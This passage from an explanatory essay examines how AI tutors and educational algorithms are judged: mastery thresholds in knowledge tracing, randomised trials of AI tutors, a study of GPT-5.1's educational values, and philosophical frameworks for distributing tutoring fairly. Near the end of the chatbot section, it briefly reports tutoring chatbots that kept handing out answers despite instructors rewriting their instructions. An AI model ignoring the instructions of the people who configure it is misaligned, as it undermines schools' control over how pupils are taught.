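Suppose Ines starts with L at 0.4, and that S is 0.1, G is 0.2 and T is 0.1. The chance that she knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that she doesn't know it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If she gets the question right, L′ is 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75, and the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. A wrong answer would lower her estimate from 0.4 to 0.17.

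*Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) points out that the basic model assumes pupils never forget a skill and can't adapt to how fast each one learns. A slow learner may be credited with mastery too soon, while a fast one may do needless exercises. Better models can reduce these errors. But a pupil who has memorised a rule for adding fractions, without understanding why it works, will also reach a high L, the estimated probability of mastery. Whether she has mastered fractions depends on what the school wants her to know.

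### When to let a pupil move on

The *mastery threshold* is the value of L at which the system lets a pupil go on to new material. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) traces the familiar threshold of 0.95 to early work on BKT. A second correct answer would raise Ines's L to 0.945 and a third to 0.989, so she would need three correct answers at a threshold of 0.95 but only two at 0.90.

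A low threshold moves more pupils on before they are ready, while a high one keeps more of them practising what they already know, which uses up time and may bore them. Suppose that moving a pupil on too early does A times as much harm as making her answer one needless question. Counting only these two mistakes, the system should move her on when L, the estimated probability that she has mastered the skill, is above A ÷ (A + 1). A threshold of 0.95 then means that A is 19, and one of 0.80 means that A is 4. A teacher might want the higher threshold for basic reading and the lower one for an optional topic. A school that accepts the supplier's setting also accepts a trade-off between these two mistakes.

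Evidence that strict rules help pupils learn is modest. Meng and colleagues cite a randomised study of the tutoring program ALEKS in which a stricter rule slightly improved what students remembered, though the effect varied between students and subjects. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a simpler rule with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. Some had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, while others could move on after attempting one. The rule raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later.

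Pupils under the rule attempted an average of 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and got 1.2 more right. Some probably reached three correct answers in a row through persistence and luck. The later test had only one question for each type of exercise, so it may have missed a small benefit. Even so, a school that counted pupils who "reached mastery" would have seen a large improvement that the test did not confirm.

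### The same threshold in different models

Many newer systems use neural networks that predict the chance that a pupil will get the next question right, which is different from the chance that she knows the skill. With Ines's slip rate, a pupil who certainly knew the skill would have only a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly. A system that required a predicted chance of 95 per cent would never move her on to the next skill.

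In an October 2026 study, Meng and colleagues applied 12 mastery thresholds to six models, using students' practice records from the United States, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. On the American maths data, a threshold of 0.80 let pupils advance in 89 per cent of cases (each case being one pupil's work on one skill) under Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), but in only 11 per cent under a neural model called deep knowledge tracing. On data from an Australian database course, the neural models advanced students in every case and BKT in only 67 per cent. A supplier that replaced its model but kept the same threshold could therefore greatly change how long children practise.

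The comparison is weaker evidence about BKT in general, because the version in the study predicted answers badly. Its AU-ROC was between 0.51 and 0.57 on the four datasets, hardly better than guessing. At a threshold of 0.80, pupils in the American data who advanced under BKT did so after 1.4 questions on average.

Higher thresholds did not reliably narrow gaps between students. Meng and colleagues divided students into quarters by their earlier accuracy, then compared how the strongest and weakest quarters did on up to five questions after advancing. Higher thresholds sometimes seemed to narrow the gap, partly because fewer students in the weakest quarter advanced, so the comparison included only a select group of them. In the most unequal setting, the strongest quarter advanced 3.26 times as often as the weakest.

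That ratio is not unfair in itself, since pupils who know more should advance more often. The data come from old records, where a pupil who fell short of the threshold had no more answers to analyse, whereas a live tutor would have given her more practice. Her disadvantage would depend on how much of the course she missed while catching up.

Meng and colleagues also scored each threshold with a formula that makes the trade-offs explicit:

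U = H − a × (practice needed) − c × (share of cases that do not advance)

H is the share of questions pupils get right after advancing. The weights a and c express how much a school minds extra practice and holding pupils back. Across 30 combinations of weights, the average best threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for the neural models and from 0.50 to 0.89 for BKT. Nobody could identify a best threshold from the records without first choosing a and c.

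The formula has no term for the gap between strong and weak pupils, so the researchers tested separate limits on that gap. One version required that at least a quarter of the weakest group's cases advance, and that the strongest group advance no more than twice as often as the weakest. At least one threshold met the limits they tried in 81 per cent of the combinations of model and data.

### A definition of equitable tutoring

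Tschiatschek and colleagues had proposed a formal definition of equity in 2022. Suppose a course teaches K skills. A tutoring policy, π, is equitable for a student if she learns all K of them in the shortest time that any policy could achieve:

L(π) = K, and T(π) = the minimum of T(π′) over all policies π′ for which L(π′) = K

L is the number of skills the student can expect to master, and T is the expected time it takes. A system is equitable if its policy meets this standard for every student. The researchers took the idea from two principles of medical ethics, doing the best for people and not harming them, and counted unnecessary exercises as a harm. An earlier definition required only that different groups reach the same level of knowledge, which a tutor could achieve by giving everyone a vast number of exercises.

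The 2022 definition assumes that every student can master every skill. The researchers acknowledge that if some students cannot, no system could be equitable, and they suggest using each student's own maximum instead. Somebody would then have to estimate that maximum, and if the estimate for a disabled child were too low, the system could stop teaching her early and still meet the definition.

The definition also can't settle conflicts between students. Suppose a quick student needs 5 questions and a slow student needs 20 under one policy, while under another the quick student needs 7 and the slow student 15. Neither policy is more equitable under the definition, because each is faster for one student. Choosing between them requires a distributive principle, such as giving priority to the student who is further behind.

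### Engagement and time on task

Use is worth measuring because a tutor can't teach pupils who ignore it. LA School Report describes a study in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week on an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although schools expected two half-hour sessions.

How many pupils count as engaged depends heavily on the definition. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona used Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Half solved at least two problems a week, but only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week. Those who solved more problems got higher test scores than similar pupils, though they may have been keener on maths to begin with.

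Learning can improve while engagement stays the same. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes and compared those classes with others that got the tools a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The trial found no detectable change in engagement or satisfaction, so a university that judged the tools by course evaluations would have seen no benefit. The engagement data were patchy, though, because some classes recorded attendance and others recorded homework or time online.

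More conversation does not guarantee more learning either. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) had 20 students research one topic with ChatGPT and another with Google. The students wrote richer, more specific queries to ChatGPT than to Google, but their essays afterwards were no better. The study was very small, and the sessions lasted ten minutes.

Still, tutoring software sometimes improves learning by increasing engagement. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a trial of software that chose the order of problems for each student. It raised scores on a handwritten exam by 0.15 SD, almost entirely because students spent more time, made more attempts and used the tutor better. The Hechinger Report notes that the students, who were Taiwanese, had volunteered for an optional programming course and that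 many were highly motivated. For pupils who have to attend, extra minutes may show little more than that the software was left open.

### Performance with help and without it

A pupil with a chatbot can produce correct work without learning how to do it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a test of this in Turkish high schools. As Oreopoulos and colleagues describe the experiment, researchers randomly assigned students to practise maths without AI, with open-ended access to GPT-4, or with a guarded version set up as a tutor. Both kinds of AI improved practice scores, the guarded version more so.

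The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with open-ended access did worse than those who had never had AI, by 17 per cent according to Ramirez (2026). Her headline, *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math*, combines figures for different groups. The 127 per cent gain was for students with the guarded tutor, who avoided the later harm but showed no clear benefit in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions a success.

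Students can benefit from open access to an AI tutor. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone or with a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. The exam carried a reward, which may have encouraged students to use the tutor to learn.

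Testing students without AI closes a measurement gap if the aim is independent knowledge, but people may disagree about the aim. A future accountant who will always have software at work could reasonably care more about what she can do with it, while a nurse may need to calculate a dose when the computer is down.

### Three trials with different outcomes

Three randomised trials from 2026 show how much a verdict on AI tutors depends on the outcome measured and on who benefits. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers maths lessons in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) covers remedial maths in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers courses at the University of Maryland.

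| Trial | Outcome | Average effect | Use of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 students | Maths test after eight weeks of lessons | +0.26 SD | 69% had at least 12 hours |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | The median pupil sent it messages on a third of practice days |
| University of Maryland, 2,379 students | Final course grade | −0.37 SD among sections of the same course | About 15% used it at least once |

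In Sierra Leone, teachers built half of their maths lessons around the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, with students working in pairs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gain ran from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations (SD). Stronger students gained more, with the effect rising by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of earlier attainment. If this relationship is linear, students one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD and those one below it about 0.06 SD. The result would satisfy a minister who wanted to raise the national average but not one who wanted to narrow gaps, because the lessons widened them, even though weaker students probably learned a little more too. Google says it wants its tools to help students who start behind the most, and that this will take deliberate work. It also considers the high level of use as promising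 as the test results, which arguably gives engagement too much weight.

The Tennessee pupils used the Khan Academy practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Nearly all (96 per cent) tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were similar to those in earlier, non-randomised studies of Khan Academy without AI, so they may have come from the practice alone. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but most students don't.

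Oreopoulos and Low also estimated that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 SD. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls this "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The estimate is reasonable for pupils who take part all year, but the lower figure is more useful to a district deciding whether to assign the program, because it includes pupils who leave remedial classes partway through.

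Maryland's result looks much worse. Among sections of the same course, recorded participation, such as quizzes and discussion posts, fell by 0.90 SD, and the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but the evidence for this was weaker.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Bartanen (2026) doubts that the tutor caused these losses, because so few students used it. If it had affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about two standard deviations to produce the average drop of 0.29. The tutor could have changed how instructors taught, or the instructors who had it may have been stricter markers. With only 15 instructors in each group, random assignment might not have evened out such differences.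 The trial justifies caution about introducing this tool across the university, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring itself reduces learning.

### The educational values of a chatbot

Khanmigo's designers said that the tutor should coach pupils and not hand over answers. A general chatbot may be built without any such educational principle, but its replies still involve choices that a teacher would recognise. If a boy types that he is stuck and feels stupid, the chatbot might comfort him, offer a hint, solve the problem or suggest that he talk to an adult. The way it responds comes from the text it was built on and from training in which people rated its answers. Raters who liked warm replies would have made it warmer, whether or not they had thought about how a school should treat an upset child.

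*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) tried to measure such leanings in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The study began by asking experts mostly about what an AI system should value if schools are to use it. Ten of them produced 48 principles in a workshop, and a panel of 23 then rated each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted a principle as agreed if at least 70 per cent of the panel gave it an 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. The panel agreed on 29 of the 48 by this standard, including tolerance of mistakes and time for deep learning.

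Autenrieth turned each principle into three short scenarios, one that followed it, one neutral and one that went against it. The model had to choose between every possible pair of the 144 scenarios, ten times per pair, which made 102,960 choices. Half of the repetitions reversed the order of the options. Autenrieth then gave each scenario an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, that best explained the choices:

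chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability, which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal. The fitted scores correctly predicted 93 per cent of the pairs. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled trios were inconsistent, with the model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

Automatically adapting material for pupils with impaired sight scored highest, at +6.62, and presenting Western culture as superior scored lowest, at −9.65. Classifying students by performance, which early warning systems do routinely, scored −6.33. The model's choices mostly matched the experts' views where the experts agreed.

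The experts were most divided about emotion, where none of the four principles met the standard for agreement. In a later round with 17 experts, one wanted AI to give emotional support directly, eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the pupil to a person, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the situation. GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotion in 60 per cent of the comparisons that included them, the highest share for any of the eight areas.

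Autenrieth concludes that the model takes sides where experts disagree. The consistency of its choices supports this, but the 60 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure includes the scenarios that went against each principle, so an area could score well just because its bad examples were mild. The model also had to answer "A" or "B", although nearly half of the experts had said the right approach depends on the situation. The study tested one model, in German, and did not observe it teaching. Newer models may choose differently.

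The three tutor trials all measured success by test scores or grades, a choice the same panel would have questioned. When the experts ranked four kinds of educational performance, none put the achievement-oriented kind first and 82 per cent put it last.

Schools can specify some of what they want a chatbot to do, but few may do so, and the chatbot may not follow their instructions. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. In the trial at 19 universities, one professor rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times, but "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

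## Normative criteria that could be stated outright

A school that writes instructions for a chatbot, or asks a supplier to lower a mastery threshold, has to decide what it wants for its pupils and put it into words. *Educational goods and values* (2016), by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift and the social scientists Helen Ladd and Susanna Loeb, offers a vocabulary for this. They also devised the example of the superintendent with two schools. Their book, *Educational Goods* (2018), applies the same ideas to school funding, accountability and parental choice.

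### Educational goods and childhood goods

*Educational goods* are the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that children develop for their own benefit and that of others. Attitudes are conscious, while dispositions are inclinations that may be unconscious. The two can differ, as when someone who believes in regular exercise still takes the lift every morning. Schools should usually aim for both, which makes their success hard to test. An exam can show that a pupil knows how a law is passed, but not whether she will listen to people who oppose it.

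These goods matter because they help people to flourish, or live lives that go well. Brighouse and colleagues aim at opportunities to flourish, since a school can't control an adult's luck or choices. They don't defend a complete theory of a good life. Instead, they name six capacities that they think everyone needs in a modern society:

| Capacity | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Economic productivity | Being able and inclined to do work that earns a living |
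| Personal autonomy | Making well-informed judgements about how to live, and having the strength of character to act on them |
| Democratic competence | Using political institutions to press one's own interests while giving due weight to other people's |
| Treating others as moral equals | Regarding everyone as having the same basic moral status, whatever their talents or background |
| Healthy personal relationships | Kindness, trust, emotional openness and a willingness to take risks with one's feelings |
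| Personal fulfilment | Discovering and getting good at satisfying pursuits, such as music, sport, science or religious practice |

Exam passes and on-time graduation are mainly evidence about the first of these capacities. Promoting one capacity can also hinder another. Supporters of teaching pupils in separate classes by measured ability may say that it builds the skills that lead to economic success. Opponents worry that pupils will stop seeing each other as equals, especially where measured ability goes with race or class. A program that sorts pupils into classes to maximise average scores reflects only the supporters' argument.

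*Childhood goods* are features of a child's daily life that matter regardless of what they contribute to her development, such as purposeless play, naive curiosity and carefreeness. In *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood*, the philosopher Brennan objects to a common view that only adults' welfare counts and that a good childhood is valuable for what it adds to adult life. Brighouse and colleagues give the example of frequent, rigorous tests that raise achievement but make some children very anxious. Even if the anxiety had no lasting effects, a school might reasonably accept lower achievement to spare them. A tutoring system with a high mastery threshold raises a similar question, because the extra practice takes up part of a childhood and the system records only what the child learned.

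Four other values can limit what a school or government does to promote educational goods:

- *Parents' interests.* Parents want a say in how their children grow up, and some want to raise them in a particular faith.
- *Respect for democratic processes.* Officials might be able to move money from rich schools to poor ones through a mechanism too opaque for voters to understand. If voters would oppose the policy once they understood it, respect for democracy may be a reason not to go ahead, even if the result would be fairer. A complicated funding formula could be a mechanism of this kind.
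- *Freedom of residence and occupation.* A state could improve weak schools by conscripting talented adults to teach in them, but few people would accept this.
- *Other goods.* Money for schools is money that a government can't spend on health, housing or transport.

### Four steps to a decision

Brighouse and colleagues suggest a four-step procedure. A decision-maker identifies the values at stake, identifies the options that bear on them, uses evidence to assess each option against those values, and chooses the option with the best expected result overall. She may need to go back and forth between the steps. For example, an official who wants to improve the job prospects of the worst-placed students might consider rewarding schools for higher test scores. She might then remember that this could harm personal relationships or make school less enjoyable, and return to the first step to add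 relationships and enjoyment to her list of values.

One of their examples is an official choosing among three proposed charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The organisation behind the first has the best record of raising disadvantaged students' achievement, but its strict discipline makes many children less happy. The second is slightly worse for achievement but better for other educational goods. The third is best at preparing students for democracy but does slightly less for disadvantaged students in other ways. Evidence has helped the official see these trade-offs, but she still has to decide between them.

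The framework gives no guidance on how to weigh the values. Its authors acknowledge this and say they know of no method for putting the different parts of a flourishing life on a common scale, although they mention that some researchers ask panels of experts for numerical weights. An official can make a judgement without such numbers, but a program that ranks options needs a rule for combining several goods. The framework can therefore show a developer what a target variable leaves out, but not what to maximise.

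### Objections to the framework

In 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy of Education* published a symposium on the book. It opens with a summary by Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues (2020), followed by five commentaries and a reply.

Hand (2020), in *Two Worries about Educational Goods*, argues that the list of capacities omits the most fundamental one, rationality, which he describes as responsiveness to reasons. Someone who denies climate change or refuses to vaccinate her children may have a good job, vote, treat others as equals and enjoy a happy marriage, so she could have all six capacities and still fail to respond to very good reasons. The 2016 paper already partly covers this, because its account of democratic competence includes a basic ability to apply reason and evidence to other people's arguments. But a decision about a child's vaccination is not mainly a political argument, so the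 gap is real. Hand admits he has no tidy way to fill it, since rationality is broader than the other capacities and is also part of them.

Hand's other worry is that the framework gives weight to parents' interests, including wealthy parents' interest in giving their children an advantage. He thinks that only parents' rights should count, and that these cover protecting a child's fundamental interests and having a close family relationship. Policymakers have to deal with parents' other preferences, but on his view satisfying them has no value in itself. This position would change how we judge a school-matching algorithm, which treats every family's first choice as equally worth satisfying. On his view, a match is no better for satisfying a parent's wish for rich classmates.

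Bagelman (2020), in *Considering Epistemic Violence, Scarcity and Student Voice in Relation to Educational Goods*, raises three objections. The first is that treating a single idea of the good as universal has been a feature of colonisation, which required marginalised peoples to assimilate. Brighouse and colleagues had partly limited their claim, writing that their framework has broad but perhaps not universal relevance. The second is that their emphasis on scarcity and trade-offs leaves too little room for solutions in which nobody has to lose. This is a useful warning to a school that assumes it can afford only twelve tutors, but it doesn't help the school decide who gets the twelve places in the meantime. The third is that students have little voice in the book. Bagelman suggests using students' own reports and priorities to assess childhood goods, which a school could do with a short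 survey.

Curren (2020) argues in *Educational Goods and the Ethical Dimensions of Educational Policy and Practice* that the book gives policymakers a valuable orientation but needs additions before it can guide other parts of educational practice, including what schools teach, who has authority over it and how they exercise that authority. A school that uses an early warning system is deciding how to exercise authority when it chooses how to tell a pupil that the software has flagged her.

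The four authors' reply, *Educational Goods Reconsidered* (2020), addresses these criticisms under headings that include rationality and truth, parochialism, disagreement, "adultism" (bias towards the concerns of adults), and educational goods that matter apart from their consequences. On the last of these, the opening summary had already allowed that people may have a moral claim to autonomy even where it does not make their lives go better, and that such a claim could limit the pursuit of other goods.

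Outside the symposium, the education researcher Jay Greene called the framework "insolvably complex", according to *Values in Education*, APPAM's account of a conference session on the book. The framework lists 14 entries (six capacities, three distributive values and five others), and a busy head teacher is unlikely to go through them all each time she buys software. Brighouse and colleagues address this general worry in their paper, noting that not every value is at stake in every decision. Greene preferred to leave more decisions to local politics, but that would only change who has to make the trade-offs.

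### One tutoring place and four pupils

A *distributive principle* is a rule for comparing how a good is spread across people. The framework includes three: equality, adequacy and benefiting the less advantaged. Each is too vague for a program to follow. "Benefiting the less advantaged" could mean giving their gains extra weight or always putting the least advantaged first, and these can lead to different choices. Some people also care only about the total amount of the good.

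Suppose a school has one tutoring place and four pupils who could take it. The pass mark is 60, and the school knows how many points each pupil would gain.

| Pupil | Score now | Gain from tutoring | Score with tutoring | Gain in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 34 | 0.125 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 55 | 0.201 |
| C | 58 | 6 | 64 | 0.098 |
| D | 80 | 12 | 92 | 0.140 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the new score minus that of the old one. It makes a point worth more to a pupil with a low score than to one with a high score. A program could follow any of these five rules:

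| Principle | In words | Rule for the program | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | Do the most good overall | Choose the largest gain in points | D |
| Equality | Reduce the gap between pupils | Make the highest score minus the lowest as small as possible | A |
| Adequacy | Get everyone to an acceptable level | Maximise the number of pupils who score at least 60 | C |
| Priority to the worse off | Count a gain for more if the pupil has less | Choose the largest gain in log score | B |
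| Raising the lowest | Make the worst position as good as possible | Maximise the lowest score | A |

Each pupil gets the place under at least one rule, and the school could defend any of the four choices to a parent. Software that ranks pupils by their risk of failing would choose A, who has the lowest score. Equality and raising the lowest also favour A, but the school could use the software without anyone there having adopted either principle. The match is partly a coincidence, because a ranking by risk would still give A the place if tutoring did nothing for A, and neither principle would then justify that choice.

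### Total gain

The case for maximizing total gain is that a point of learning is worth the same to whoever gets it, so a school with one tutor should assign her where she adds the most learning. A student's learning may also benefit other people. Brighouse and Swift (2009), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that developing talent benefits both the person who has it and those she later serves in a demanding job.

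The main objection is that the rule ignores how well a pupil is already doing. D gets help instead of B because D would gain two more points, although D is already 20 points above the pass mark and B is 15 below it. If stronger pupils generally gain more from a program, as they did from the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone, maximizing total gain will keep directing help to them.

### Equality

Brighouse and colleagues suggest that equality is a sensible default because children have equal moral status and are not fundamentally responsible for their choices. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) discusses a related view, that justice should remove the effects of bad luck people did not cause, as far as possible. Education is also partly a *positional good*, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. If A and D later apply for the same job, tutoring D lowers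 A's chances, even though A's score hasn't changed.

The classic argument against equality is the *levelling-down objection*. If the school cancelled an advanced class and D's score fell to 70, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would shrink from 50 to 40. Tutoring A would reduce it only to 46. A program designed to minimize the gap, if it could choose either option, would cancel the class even though that would help nobody.

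Anderson and her fellow philosopher Debra Satz use this objection to argue for adequacy instead. Brighouse and Swift accept that equality on its own would favour levelling down, but reply that an egalitarian can hold other values too. They rank at least two above educational equality: improving the lives of those with the worst prospects, and close relationships between parents and children. They would therefore reject making every child attend school for 12 hours a day, 50 weeks a year, from the age of two and a half, even if it equalised opportunities.

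This reply convincingly answers the charge that egalitarians must level down, but it also means that equality rarely decides a case alone. Brighouse and Swift think the principle is still worth stating because it makes people ask why an inequality is supposedly unavoidable. They doubt that unequal schooling often benefits everyone in the end, as its defenders may claim, in societies where most new wealth goes to high earners. Their example is wealthy Londoners who buy second homes in rural Wales and drive up prices, so that local children can't afford to stay.

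A program also needs a definition of the gap. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, measures the differences between people relative to the average. By that measure, giving the place to B leaves the scores slightly more equal (0.172) than giving it to A (0.174). If a school asked only for "the most equal result", whoever wrote the code would therefore decide between A and B by choosing the measure.

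### Adequacy

Anderson (2007), in *Fair Opportunity in Education*, describes how American campaigners for disadvantaged children had wanted states to spend equally on rich and poor pupils, but increasingly asked states to bring every pupil up to an adequate level. Several state constitutions can support such a demand in court. An adequacy threshold also gives a child a definite claim, since a school that leaves her below it has failed her, however well it does on average.

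Anderson and Satz set the threshold much higher than basic literacy, and a pass mark of 60 in maths is a weak proxy for what they require. As Brighouse and Swift explain, they want an education that lets everyone deal with one another as equals in public life. For Anderson, this means that future leaders must be able to understand and sympathise with the people over whom they will have power. Satz wants people outside the elite not to feel inferior or behave deferentially. In *Equality, Adequacy, and Educational Policy*, Satz (2008) adds that a system that completely separates poor and minority children from wealthier ones can't be adequate for a democracy, whatever its results.

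Brighouse and colleagues point out that adequacy gives no guidance once everyone is above the threshold. If a school where all pupils are doing well enough receives a grant, the principle doesn't favour any way of spending it, yet some ways seem better than others. *Inadequate for democracy* uses the name "democratic sufficientarianism" for the view that once every child reaches the level required for citizenship, inequalities above it are unobjectionable. An egalitarian would answer that those inequalities still affect who gets the best jobs. In the article about the superintendent, Ladd and colleagues admit that any choice of threshold is "somewhat random".

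Counting the pupils who pass favours those just below the pass mark, so C gets the place although B has a lower score and would gain more. The school could instead add up how far each pupil falls short of 60 and try to reduce the total. Tutoring A would cut the total by 4 points, tutoring B by 10 and tutoring C by 2, so B would get the place. Both are ways of pursuing adequacy, and a supplier could describe either as "getting more pupils to the standard".

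### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished priority from equality in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. According to what he called the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are in absolute terms, regardless of how they compare with others. Parfit compared this to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

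Priority avoids the levelling-down objection, because lowering D's score benefits no one. It also leaves room for efficiency. A has a stronger claim than B to each point, but B gains two and a half times as many, which is enough to outweigh A's claim under the log rule. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman relies on the distinction between priority and equality when discussing private schools. Government spending on poor children's education relieves their deprivation whether or not it narrows any gap. Restricting what rich parents may spend is harder to justify on grounds of priority, since one would have to show that it benefits the poor, which may be possible where education is positional.

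Deciding how much extra weight the worse off should get is difficult. Under one common family of rules, a score of s has the value s^(1 − e) ÷ (1 − e), or ln s when e is 1, and the best option is the one that adds the most value. A higher e gives the worse off more priority. When e is 0, a point is worth the same to everyone and the place goes to D. The place also goes to D when e is 0.25, but it goes to B when e is 0.5, 1 or 2, and to A when e is 3. C does not get the place at any positive value of e, because B starts lower and gains more.

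The log rule also depends on how the test reports its scores. If the test added 200 points to every score, as some tests with a minimum score of 200 effectively do, D would have the largest gain in log score, at 0.042 compared with 0.040 for B, even though the pupils and the tutor were the same. A school that wants to use this rule therefore has to explain what a score of zero means and why a ten-point gain from 45 matters more than a twelve-point gain from 80.

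### Raising the lowest

This rule resembles the *difference principle* of the philosopher John Rawls, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Its appeal is that the worst-off person can't complain that the school made her worse off for the sake of people who already had more. Rawls intended the principle for a society's main institutions, and it is much less plausible as a way to allocate one tutor, because A would get the place for a gain of a tenth of a point even if B could have gained 50.

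Defenders might answer that a school should consider pupils' whole lives. Brighouse and colleagues distinguish between giving the less advantaged more education and doing what most improves their prospects for flourishing. A pupil with a severe cognitive impairment may eventually gain more from better medicine or technology than from extra lessons, so she might benefit from resources that help others become scientists. This is a legitimate argument for some inequalities, but it is easy to abuse because a school can rarely check whether the promised benefits reach her.

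None of the five rules takes account of why a pupil has a low score. Brighouse and Swift defend a version of equal opportunity under which a person's chances may depend on talent and effort but not on social class. If B scored 45 because her last school had no maths teacher, they would see an unfairness that can't be detected from the score alone. A rule could include such information if the school had collected it. The rule would also need estimates of the gains from tutoring, which Wisconsin could not estimate precisely even for large groups.

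### Equal error rates and equally reliable flags

Measures of fairness between groups, such as the two ways of counting Wisconsin's false alarms, are also moral criteria, because each protects a different interest.

Suppose that an early warning system flags 60 per cent of the pupils who will drop out and 10 per cent of those who won't. These rates are the same in two groups of 1,000 pupils, but 30 per cent of the first group drop out and 10 per cent of the second:

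| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who will drop out | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Pupils who won't drop out | 700 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 90 |
| All flagged pupils | 250 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 40% |

In general, if p is the share of a group who drop out, t the share of those pupils whom the system flags, and f the share of other pupils whom it flags, then:

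share of flags that are right = tp ÷ [tp + f(1 − p)]

If t and f are the same in both groups and f is above zero, the result must differ when p differs. The developer could make flags in the second group right 72 per cent of the time by cutting the false-alarm rate there to 2.6 per cent. But pupils in the first group who were going to graduate would then be almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second.

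People who favour equal error rates want to protect pupils from being treated worse because of their group. They think pupils who will graduate should face the same risk of a false alarm whatever their group, and pupils who will drop out should have the same chance of being noticed. People who favour equally reliable flags want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. If a counsellor learns that most flags in the second group are wrong, she may start to ignore them, and the 60 pupils there who will drop out would then lose her help. If she trusts all flags equally, she will spend more than half of her time in that group on pupils who would have graduated anyway.

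A third measure compares the share of pupils the system flags in each group, here 25 and 15 per cent. Equal shares would prevent one group from carrying a stigmatising label more often than another. If flagged pupils receive tutoring, though, equal shares would direct some of it away from the group in which more pupils drop out.

As in Wisconsin, the most important measure depends on whether a flag leads to help or suspicion. A perfect model would remove the conflict because it would flag everyone it should and nobody else.

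These measures are also open to the levelling-down objection. If false alarms affected 10 per cent of graduates in one group and 2.6 per cent in the other, a developer could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging more pupils in the second group. The software would then pass the test without making any pupil better off. Group averages also do not show how errors are distributed within a group, where they might fall mostly on the poorest members.

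### What the rules leave out

*Education, Sufficiency, and the Relational Egalitarian Ideal* observes that egalitarians who write about education usually focus on how to distribute it and overlook equality in how people relate to one another. Brighouse and Swift discuss a study in Amsterdam, which found that disadvantaged children of immigrants did better academically in segregated schools than in integrated ones. On this evidence, any of the five rules could favour segregation if applied to test scores. But segregation might leave children from different backgrounds less able to treat each other as equals. Brighouse and Swift don't find it obvious whether academic achievement or equal relations should take priority.

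Respect depends largely on how a school carries out a decision. If B's teacher tells her privately that a place has come up and asks whether she would like it, B may feel that the school believes in her. Reading out a list of "priority pupils" in front of the class could humiliate her, although the calculated gain in log score would be the same in both cases.

B may also not want the place. She might play in a band after school and would rather barely pass maths than give it up. A school could program a rule that nobody has to accept tutoring, which would protect her choice without giving it a numerical value. But the school would have to decide at what age and for which subjects a child's refusal should be final. Brighouse and colleagues value the capacity for autonomy partly because it lets people choose activities that reflect who they are, and a pupil who never gets to make such choices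 has little chance to develop it.

Maths and music also have no obvious common scale. If B could keep her place in the band by seeing the tutor at lunchtime, but would gain only 6 points in maths instead of 10, she and the school would have to decide whether the band is worth 4 points of maths. They can't work that out from her scores.

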